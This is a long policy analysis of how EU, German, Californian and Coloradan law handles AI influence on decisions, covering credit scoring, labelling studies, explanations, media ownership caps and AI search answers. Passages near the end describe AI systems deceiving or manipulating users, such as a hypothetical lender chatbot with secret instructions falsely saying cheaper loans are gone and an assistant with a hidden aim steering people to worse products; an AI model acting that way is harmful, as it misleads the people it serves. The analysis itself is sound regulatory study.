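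None of the four rules requires a company to publish the aggregate effect of its AI on users' decisions. The closest measures are only proposals. For example, Boudreaux proposes tracking how often humans override AI, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Colorado's new chatbot law requires an annual report to the state's attorney general. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the report's metrics cover how well safeguards work, for instance in conversations about suicide. They don't cover how much a chatbot influences its users' choices.

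These laws mostly protect people when an organisation makes decisions about them. Someone who asks an assistant which loan to take is making her own decision, so the laws require little more than telling her that she is talking to AI. Colorado's law expressly excludes advertising, product recommendations and search from the decisions it covers, so it does not apply to a bank's chatbot that keeps recommending the bank's own credit card.

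### The rules in force in December 2026

Of the duties described here, only those of the GDPR and part of the AI Act already apply. According to the timetable in iRights.Lab (2026), a German research organisation, the AI Act's labelling duties started on 2 August 2026, though makers of existing content generators received some extra months to add machine-readable marks. The Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, were due to start on the same day, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Under that timetable, a European lender already owes borrowers what the GDPR requires, but not yet the explanation required by the AI Act.

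California's rules and Colorado's act both take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's act replaces a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 and repealed before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the new act. Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. His department published a draft on 11 August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, but had not issued the final version by early December.

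### How much influence is enough

A law that required disclosure for every calculation would give people more notices than they could read, so each of these laws sets a threshold. The EU's Court of Justice set one in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, the company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

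Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. This would have left a gap, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as making a decision. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, the score therefore counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score might not be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that pays it little attention, and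 SCHUFA may not know which banks those are.

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, before anyone uses it. It lists high-risk uses, but exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers, for example, software that performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a human has already finished. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a company that scores borrowers can't use the exemption.

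California sets the highest threshold. Its rules apply only when AI replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

In Colorado, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained that this threshold was much lower than California's and asked for rules that would raise it. Colorado excludes tools that only summarise, organise or translate information for human review, although a summary that leaves out a repaid debt can affect a loan decision as much as a score does.

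| Rule | When the duties begin | Whether a competent human reviewer ends them |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA ruling | A lender draws strongly on another company's score | Not if low scores still lead to refusal in almost all cases |
| AI Act | A listed system profiles people or otherwise materially influences decisions | No |
| California | AI replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes |
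| Colorado | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Sometimes, depending on the final rules |

### A loan officer who follows the score in 95 of 100 files

Suppose a bank's loan officer sees a credit score with each of 100 applications. Eighty scores are above the bank's cut-off and 20 are below it. The officer's decision matches the score in 95 of the 100 files.

The SCHUFA ruling depends on what happens to people with low scores, and the figure of 95 doesn't show that. If the officer's five departures were all loans to people below the cut-off, the bank refused 15 of the 20 low scorers, or 75 per cent, which is hard to call "almost all". If they were all refusals of people above the cut-off, the bank refused all 20. An investigator therefore needs the bank's decisions sorted by score. An applicant has only her own letter, and the credit agency may never learn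 what the bank decided.

When the score comes from an outside agency, a bank officer's nominal sign-off does not help the agency much, because an officer who stamps every refusal without reading the file does not change the refusal rate. The bank has a better chance of avoiding the rule on automated decisions if it calculates the score itself, because there is then no separate company whose score a court could treat as a decision. The dispute is then over whether the bank's own decision was "solely" automated, and the bank can point to the officer's signature. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities warned companies against fabricating human involvement and required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. To apply this requirement, an authority must find out what the officer actually did.

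Colorado's test applies to each file separately. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed to presume material influence if the score concerned the applicant, the officer reviewed it before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. That presumption would cover all 95 matching files, but the bank owes the detailed disclosure only for the 15 to 20 that were refusals. The department offered two versions of what the bank would have to show to rebut the presumption.

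Under the stricter version, an output is exempt only if its effect was trivial or the officer did not use it. The bank could show, for instance, that the officer recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score. Under the looser version, an output may also be exempt if other information played a "significantly larger role". The bank would show that the officer reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with it, and that the officer had the authority and knowledge to decide. The October revision adopted the looser version, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce.

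The difference is large. Suppose the officer writes down a decision in each file before seeing the score, and that decision matches the score in 85 files. In the other 15, the officer changes the decision to match the score in ten and keeps the original in five, which produces the 95 matches. The score has then changed ten decisions, two thirds of those where the officer first disagreed with it. Under the stricter version, the bank can rebut the presumption for the 85 files where the officer already agreed with the score, so the presumption remains for roughly the ten that the score changed. Under the looser version, the bank may be able to excuse those ten as well, because the officer opened the applicant's payslips, and payslips in a borderline case are consistent with either outcome. A log showing that the officer opened them, plus a certificate of training, would cover most of what the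 bank has to show.

The Chamber objects to the presumption itself because it treats a reviewer's agreement with a score as evidence that the score had an effect. Crenshaw is right that agreement and influence differ. In the example, the reviewer agrees with the score on 95 files, but the score changes the decision on only ten. But only the bank can tell the two apart, which is a good reason to make it produce the evidence. The Chamber would replace the presumption with factors such as the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. These factors show that a reviewer could disagree, but they don't measure how often the score prevailed when the reviewer did. Participants in Wilson and Caliskan's hiring experiment were also free to disagree, but they usually followed the biased AI.

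People who write down a decision before seeing the score may defend what they have written, which would distort the measurement. A bank could instead hide the score in a random sample of files. If the officer agreed with the hidden score in 85 per cent of 200 files, and with the visible score in 95 per cent of another 200, showing the score would have raised agreement by a net ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about six either way. None of the four laws requires this test, although it involves little more than computing some scores and not showing them.

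California's rules would not apply to this officer's decisions if the officer understood the score, analysed it with the rest of the file and had authority to depart from it, even if all 100 decisions matched the score. The rules would apply to the bank if the officer looked only at the score. The number of matches is irrelevant under the AI Act, because a credit score profiles the applicant and the exemption is never available for profiling.

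### What companies must then explain

When the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply, the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the credit agency must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

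For example, the customer might be told that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This explanation is useful because she can check the fact and may also notice that the rule seems unfair. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

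Colorado's August draft is more standardised. A company could not explain a refusal by citing its "internal standards", but it could cite the applicant's credit score and length of employment. If the company used a risk score, it would have to disclose the number. In the draft's example, a tenant must pay a double deposit because software gave her 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. She would learn this score and that it was based on her rental history and credit score, but not what score would have meant a normal deposit. The Chamber wants companies to disclose the kinds of data behind a score but keep the number private, in case people use it to work out how the model operates.

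The act lets people correct factual errors in their personal data but does not require a company to correct an opinion, prediction or score. A tenant could therefore have someone else's unpaid bill removed from her record, but she would need human review to seek a better score on the ground that the model misjudges people who have moved often.

All three jurisdictions provide for some human review. Under the GDPR, a person subject to a permitted automated decision generally has at least the right to obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. In California, a business must let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to someone with the power to overturn them, with exceptions, including for some hiring assessments. Colorado requires an opportunity for "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome, as far as is commercially reasonable.

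The Colorado act requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, understand the system's purpose and limits, and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw describes the standard as requiring only the training and authority. The act sets no numerical threshold for defaulting, and a count of reversals alone can't show whether a reviewer is doing it. An inspector could test for it by slipping files with deliberately wrong scores into the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

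Review on request also leaves most errors in place if few people ask. Suppose a faulty score leads a lender to wrongly refuse 100 loans, ten applicants appeal, and the reviewer correctly reverses those ten refusals. The other 90 applicants still have no loan. Correcting the shared model would help them, so the result of an appeal needs to reach whoever maintains it. Appeals also don't catch loans approved in error, because nobody appeals those.

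### Labels on conversations and content

The AI Act's labelling duties apply to much of what people read and watch, even when AI makes no decision about them. According to iRights.Lab, the duties cover chatbots, realistic fake images, video and audio, and published text that informs the public about matters of general interest. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a discreet notice. A plain phrase such as "partly AI-generated" is generally enough as a label.

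Text on public affairs needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption makes sense for a newspaper that checks a machine translation, but it also means that a human sign-off can remove the label, just as it can take a loan decision outside California's rules. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shifted the stance of posts while apparently improving their wording, and an editor who checked the facts could easily miss the shift.

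An early draft of the EU's labelling code showed one icon for human work, another for AI-generated work and a third for mixtures, with a ring that filled up as the AI's share of the content grew. That share may differ greatly from the AI's influence. For example, AI can write 900 words of background in an article while a human writes the headline that most people remember, or the reverse.

Labels may matter more for pictures used as evidence than for arguments. In early 2026 the German broadcaster ZDF showed unlabelled AI-generated images in a news report on the American immigration agency ICE, then apologised and removed them after public criticism. Viewers had taken the images as a record of real events, so learning their origin would have changed what the images could prove, whereas an argument for a tax cut doesn't depend on its author in this way.

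### Whether labels make people harder to sway

Experiments suggest that people can believe a label saying AI wrote a message and still be persuaded by the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as allowing drug imports or paying college athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an AI expert, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message.

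These participants were better informed but about equally persuaded. This is a problem for anyone who expects mandatory AI labels to limit AI's influence, but it isn't necessarily a failure, because a good argument is just as good when it comes from a machine.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it and less willing to share it, although the effect was a third as large as that of labelling it false. The reduction was similar for true and false headlines, so the label did not help people tell them apart, and it appeared even when a human had written the headline. Many participants assumed the label meant that AI had written the whole article without supervision. A label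 explaining how much the AI had done might prevent this mistake, which is a reason to disclose the AI's role as well as its use.

Readers have little besides the source to judge a headline by, whereas a policy message contains reasons they can assess. This may explain why the label mattered in the headline study but not in the policy message study, although the studies also differed in design and measures.

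A label that discloses AI use does not show which side the AI favours. Even a warning about bias did not help in the co-writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. One reason may be that people who are warned still don't know how far to correct, because they would have to guess what they would have thought without the assistant.

### Disclosing who pays

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers, with 179 participants. People had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled advertising more highly. Once they learned of the practice, they found it manipulative, intrusive and less trustworthy. Disclosure therefore changed what people thought of the chatbot, but the study measured their reactions more than their purchases, so it can't show whether a label would have changed what they bought.

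Research on human advisers suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this interest, their average suggestion rose from about 20 dollars to 24. The people they advised discounted the suggestions, but not by enough, and their estimates rose by about one dollar. The advisers apparently felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or expected their listeners to discount what they said.

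Something similar could happen with an AI system, even if it doesn't feel licensed. If a company trains a sales assistant on completed purchases and users slightly discount its labelled recommendations, training may favour stronger recommendations to compensate. Nobody has shown this in a deployed assistant. A test would compare both the assistant's recommendations and users' responses to a fixed recommendation before and after the label appears.

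Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but could feel more obliged to do as the adviser suggested, partly because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Chatbot users normally decide in private and have less reason to worry about giving offense, so this problem may be smaller for AI than for a human adviser in person.

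### Whether explanations improve judgment

An explanation might help the loan officer notice when a score is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* People judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

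The formula for advice introduced at the start shows how this can happen. Suppose the person and the AI are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently. The person accepts the AI's answer in 60 per cent of cases where only the AI is right and in 30 per cent of cases where only the person is right. The person's final answer is then right 76.3 per cent of the time. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, accuracy stays the same because the extra corrections and extra mistakes cancel out. But the AI now changes 23.1 per cent of answers instead of 18.9 per cent, so the explanations have increased its influence without improving the decisions.

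Understanding a model does not ensure that people catch its mistakes either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's inner workings were better at predicting its output but no more inclined to follow it. They were also worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. For a loan applicant, a reviewer's ability to correct a model's errors matters more than the ability to predict its output.

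Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave 731 people maze problems with AI help across five studies. When a maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer quick to verify, people followed fewer wrong answers. If an AI cites a missed payment, a link to the source document might help a loan officer in the same way. A list of the ten most important variables would add reading without giving the officer anything to check.

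Changing the order of work may help more than adding information. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made 199 people engage with a problem, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's suggestion or by waiting for it. People relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than with simple explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. A bank that chooses software by staff satisfaction, or a company that trains an assistant on user approval, would therefore tend to reject them. The result also supports Colorado's stricter standard, because a lender that wanted to use the clearest form of rebuttal would have its officers record a judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion.

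All of these experiments study explanations given to the person making the decision. Most legal duties to explain serve the person who was refused. Her trust in the score matters less than whether she can find a mistake, decide whether to appeal, or learn what to change before she applies again. An experiment to test this would send refused applicants different explanation letters and compare how many in each group find errors and win appeals.

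### Disclosure to auditors, courts and rivals

Defenders of transparency can reply that a label or explanation can be useful without changing the reader's mind. Most people never read a company's accounts, but auditors and investors do, and the prospect of their scrutiny changes how the company behaves. OQ's request for her data did not get her a loan, but it led to a ruling that binds courts across the EU. The case of the customer who could not get a ten-euro phone contract led to an equally binding ruling on explanations.

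Individual disclosures can also reveal concentration when people combine them. Under Colorado's act, an applicant like Kyle Behm, rejected by several employers that used the same hiring algorithm, could ask each employer which system it used and who developed it. A union or newspaper that collected 500 such answers could see whether most of the systems came from one developer. The answers would still leave out applicants who never asked and those who were hired, so they could show how widely a system was used but not how many outcomes it had changed.

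Records of software versions could help with that. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years, and these may include version identifiers and lists of changes. Suppose a developer updates its scoring model on 1 March and refusal rates at 30 lenders that use it rise from 20 to 26 per cent that week, while rates at lenders with other software stay the same. An investigator would have good evidence that the update caused the rise, without running an experiment. The evidence would be weaker if the lenders had installed the update because their borrowers were already falling behind on payments.

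A lender that learned from a competitor's disclosures which reliable borrowers its model rejects could offer them loans, which would help those borrowers and reduce the damage from the model's errors. But the Chamber's worry about reverse-engineering also applies here, since fraudsters could exploit the same information. Some details are therefore better given to an auditor than printed in a letter.

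The value of disclosure depends on someone having the time and the right to use the information. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties, and companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. In October 2026, EPIC, an American privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

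An auditor and an applicant also need different information. The applicant needs to know that a late payment lowered her score. The auditor needs to know when the loan officer first saw each score and what the officer had written before then, in order to find the ten files in which a score changed the officer's mind. Colorado's act lists neither the viewing times nor the earlier notes among the records a lender may keep to prove that it complied.

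## Attempts at enforcement, from media ownership caps to AI assistants

Unlike disclosure laws, German broadcasting law limits how many people a company can influence. When one private company's channels attract 30 per cent of the country's television viewing over a year, the law presumes that the company has dominant opinion power. The company then cannot get a licence for another channel or buy a stake in one, and regulators can make it sell holdings or give airtime to independent producers.

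The rule is now in section 60 of the Medienstaatsvertrag, the media treaty between the German states. A lower threshold of 25 per cent applies if a company also dominates a related media market, or if its television and other media together give it as much influence on opinion as a 30 per cent television share would. For this second test, a company can deduct up to five percentage points from its share: two for carrying regional programmes and three more for also giving airtime to independent producers. The Commission on Concentration in the Media (KEK) has applied the rules since 1997.

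### Converting newspapers into television

The KEK assesses broadcasters by their share of viewing time. If Germans watched an average of 200 minutes of television a day and spent 43 of them on RTL's channels, RTL's share would be 21.5 per cent. A research company measures viewing by everyone aged three and over, and a minute of a feature film counts as much as a minute of news. According to *Beurteilung der Rechenmethode der KEK zur Bestimmung von Meinungsmacht* (2006), an assessment by the market research company TNS Infratest, this method rests on the hypothesis that longer viewing means at least potentially more influence. The law therefore caps viewing share as a stand-in for influence.

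The KEK's best-known case began in August 2005, when the publisher Axel Springer sought approval to buy ProSiebenSat.1, one of the two large private television groups. Springer owned *Bild*, Germany's best-selling newspaper. ProSiebenSat.1 had 22.06 per cent of viewing, which was below both thresholds. The KEK treated the thresholds as a guide to a more general ban on dominant opinion power, and so looked at Springer's other media too. As Scheuer (2006), in *Media Law Reservations about Springer/ProSiebenSat.1 Merger*, explains, it compared each medium with television on features that the Federal Constitutional Court had singled out, mainly suggestive power, breadth of impact and topicality. It then gave each medium a weight:

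| Medium | Combined share, per cent | Weight | Television equivalent, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 22.06 | 1 | 22.1 |
| Daily newspapers | 26 | 2/3 | 17.3 |
| Online | 5.7 | 1/2 | 2.8 |
| Magazines | 8.16 | 1/10 | 0.8 |
| Television guides and radio | | 1/7 and 1/2 | About 4 |
| Total | | | 47 |
| After the five-point deduction | | | 42 |

The KEK refused the merger on 10 January 2006. Springer had been unwilling to give up ProSieben or Sat.1, the group's two largest channels, and had also rejected the KEK's proposal for an advisory council with extensive powers, including over business matters.

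The Bavarian media authority commissioned TNS Infratest to check the KEK's arithmetic. The TNS Infratest experts accepted that newspapers should count for less than television, but found no reason for a weight of two thirds. The newspaper share was based on copies sold, a poor measure of how long people read, and the experts believed that nobody in Germany had figures on reading time. For the online share, the KEK had guessed that the official count covered about half of all page views, so it halved the companies' 11.3 per cent. If it had guessed a quarter, the share would have been 2.8 per cent. The KEK also treated television guides as a separate market, so a guide counted about ten times as much towards opinion power as the news magazine *Der Spiegel*.

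TNS Infratest's most basic objection was that the KEK added up shares of different markets. A carmaker with 11 per cent of the car market and a larger share of the much smaller lorry market has 12.6 per cent of the two combined, not the sum of both shares. By the KEK's method, a company that owned every medium in Germany would score about 290 per cent. This is less damaging than it sounds, because under the law the score represents a television audience with the same influence, and that equivalent can exceed 100 per cent.

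The refusal also depended less on the newspaper weight than critics suggest. With a weight of one third, the total after the deduction would still have been about 33 points. It would have dropped below 30 only with a weight of about one fifth, though the KEK had no measurements that could rule that out.

Bavaria's media regulator, BLM, later tried to base the weights on firmer evidence. Its *MedienVielfaltsMonitor* (2014) combined companies' shares of each medium using weights that researchers had derived from data. Such weights can show how much a medium matters to people in forming opinions, but not how far any one newspaper or channel changed those opinions.

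### What the courts left of the cap

The Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, prohibited the same merger on different grounds. It found that the merged company would have too much power in television advertising, national newspaper advertising and the sale of newspapers over the counter. Springer abandoned the purchase but asked the courts to declare the media-law refusal unlawful.

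The Federal Supreme Court upheld the competition ban, according to IRIS, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. IRIS also reports that a Bavarian court found that the KEK had exceeded its authority in its decision, and that on 29 January 2014 the Federal Administrative Court made the final ruling that the takeover had been acceptable under media law. The competition authority had the easier task because it could describe market power using established measures of sales and prices.

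The 2014 ruling narrowed the law for later cases. Mainz Media Forum's *Vielfaltsicherung am Ende?* (2014), which announces a debate on the judgment, explains that the court set a normal minimum of 20 per cent of viewing after the five-point deduction. Under that rule, ProSiebenSat.1's 22.06 per cent becomes 17.06, so the KEK would not consider the newspapers. A broadcaster that earns the full deduction and stays below 25 per cent is therefore normally safe, however many newspapers or websites it owns.

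### A television test for an online public

In 2024 RTL had 21.5 per cent of German television viewing and ProSiebenSat.1 had 14.2, according to Gounalakis (2025), in *Social Media, KI & Co*. Public broadcasters, which the cap does not cover, had 52.3 per cent, and all other channels shared the remaining 12. Neither private group is close to the cap by itself, but the cap would still be an obstacle to a merger between them, which would have 35.7 per cent. If the law counted only the private channels' audience, RTL alone would exceed the cap, with 45 per cent.

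Gounalakis chairs the KEK, whose eighth report on media concentration appeared in July 2025. It mainly found that a law aimed at dominance in scheduled television no longer works. People aged 14 to 29 spend almost three times as long watching videos on social media as watching scheduled television, and the internet is now the most important route to news for German adults. The report also calls AI a "Konzentrationsbeschleuniger", an accelerator of concentration, because the large platforms already own the data that AI systems need. Its case against the television law rests on the viewing figures, not on this prediction about who can build AI systems.

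The cap on television audience share can't apply to an AI company that has no television channel. Medienanstalt MV, the media authority of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, described an equally large gap in merger control. If Google or Facebook wanted to buy ProSiebenSat.1, Germany's media concentration commission (KEK) could not begin an in-depth examination, however large the buyer's online reach, because the channels being bought had too few viewers.

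The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, requires countries to assess media mergers whatever the medium. Gounalakis sees this as an impetus for reform but notes that it provides no sanctions. Busch and Oster (2026), in *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Gutachten „Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt“*, add that it leaves out search engines. They advise the German states to introduce merger control across all media. In July 2026 the states were still preparing a new Digital Media State Treaty, according to a government notice to Schleswig-Holstein's state parliament.

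A second expert report, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), proposes a separate legal category for search engines that answer in prose. Their operators would be responsible for the answers and would have to name and link to sources, disclose how they select and rank them, treat journalistic websites without discrimination, and make especially trustworthy providers easy to find. None of these duties limits the share of the public an answer engine may serve, although Germany has nearly three decades of experience with an influence cap.

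### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The European Commission has used ordinary competition law to address AI assistants' access to users. Meta owns WhatsApp and also offers an assistant, Meta AI. On 15 October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. Ribera (2026) recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that WhatsApp users could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke until January 2026. In March 2026, Meta let rival assistants back in for a fee.

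EU law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. To impose a temporary order, the European Commission had to show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, according to its 9 June press release, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission found that Meta had dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and that the new fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. It gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms. Defying the order could cost Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover.

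Meta said it would appeal. It complained in a statement that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until June 2029 or until the investigation ends, whichever comes first. The full decision, published in October, also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

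The Commission issued the order less than eight months after Meta announced the ban, whereas the courts took eight years to settle the Springer case. One reason is that the Commission didn't have to measure anyone's influence on opinion. It needed evidence about the messaging market, the terms of access and the likely damage to competitors, and Meta's published terms supplied part of that evidence.

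For the same reason, the order may do little about concentrated influence. It stops Meta from using a messaging service to steer people towards its own assistant. But if most people who leave Meta AI choose ChatGPT, already the most used assistant in the United States, the largest provider's share could grow. Rival assistants also widen the range of advice only to the extent that their errors and leanings differ. The order does give users a practical way to leave, which matters on Pettit's view of domination even if few people use it.

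### AI answers under German media law

In January 2026, German media authorities opened proceedings against Google, over its AI Overviews, and against Perplexity, an AI search engine. Germany's State Media Treaty regulates media intermediaries, which are services that select and present content from others. Those that average more than a million users a month must explain how they choose and place information, name a representative in Germany and not discriminate against journalistic websites.

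The authorities' joint licensing and supervision commission, the ZAK, ruled against both Google and Perplexity. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026) dates the Google decision to 14 July. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, the ZAK found that Google had favoured its own content by placing its AI summaries above the links, which pushed journalistic websites down the page. It also found Google's disclosures inadequate. Perplexity had no German representative and had not published the required information. The decisions took effect immediately, and the companies had a month to appeal. Hartung reports in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* that the decisions require the companies to stop obstructing journalistic providers, supply the missing information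 and appoint a representative.

The ZAK treats the prose of an AI answer as the company's own content and the links beside it as other people's. A Munich court had already taken the same view of the prose in May 2026, when it barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI summaries. Google said it would appeal. The distinction matters because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) shields services from liability for information their users provide. Oster and Busch argue that this shield does not cover an AI answer, because the system condenses and rewords its sources. They would make an exception where users can clearly see that the service is only reproducing someone else's material.

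The authorities could establish discrimination from the order of items on the page, without showing that any reader had changed an opinion. However, the remedy may also do little to change readers' opinions. The Decoder doubts that moving the links higher would change much, because readers seldom click on the sources of an AI answer. A rule about placement protects publishers' chance of being seen, but a reader who stops after the summary still gets all her information from Google.

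In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority chose a different remedy for the same product, announcing that publishers would be able to keep their material out of Google's AI summaries, as Cousins (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence*. This improves publishers' bargaining position, but it could make the summaries worse. If newspapers withdraw and lobby groups do not, Google will answer the same number of questions from a narrower set of sources.

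### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating influence directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

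The ban thus depends on the comparison that defines influence, between what people decided and what they would have decided otherwise. Suppose a lender's chatbot has secret instructions to talk indebted customers into a costly loan, and tells them that cheaper loans are no longer available. The instructions would be evidence of the aim, and the false statement would be evidence of the technique. The authority would still have to show that the technique changed customers' decisions, for example by comparing them with the decisions of customers who used the chatbot before it had those instructions.

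Most of the influence described so far would fall outside the ban. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, an assistant with a hidden aim steered people towards worse products. That looks like deception, but overspending on a fitness tracker is hardly significant harm. An assistant that honestly recommends one hotel chain to ten million travellers uses no forbidden technique. These limits are deliberate, since a ban on every message that changes a decision would cover advertising, teaching and medical advice. As a result, the ban prohibits serious abuse however many people a system reaches, but it does not limit concentration.

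### Whether EU law reaches edits that shift opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who found that language models shift the stance of posts they edit, argue from the duties in the AI Act that such edits are legal in the EU. Companies that build general-purpose models must document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for bias towards one side. The Act lists systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, but a tool for improving posts isn't intended for that. The duty to label AI-written text on public affairs seldom applies to platforms. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the researchers think a biased edit probably doesn't qualify, because the Act's examples are illegal, false or discriminatory content.

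The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, seems to weaken that last step. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories must always assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It gives particular attention to influence that people can't reasonably detect. The content doesn't have to be false or illegal to fit this description. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

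Still, the code covers few of the edits that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. The duties on systemic risk presumptively begin at 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A common estimate of that figure is six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each fragment of text in its training. Google's Gemma 3 12B has 12 billion parameters and learned from about 12 trillion fragments. That gives

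6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³,

or less than a tenth of the threshold. A platform with 50 million users could run this model on every post without bringing it under the duties on systemic risk.

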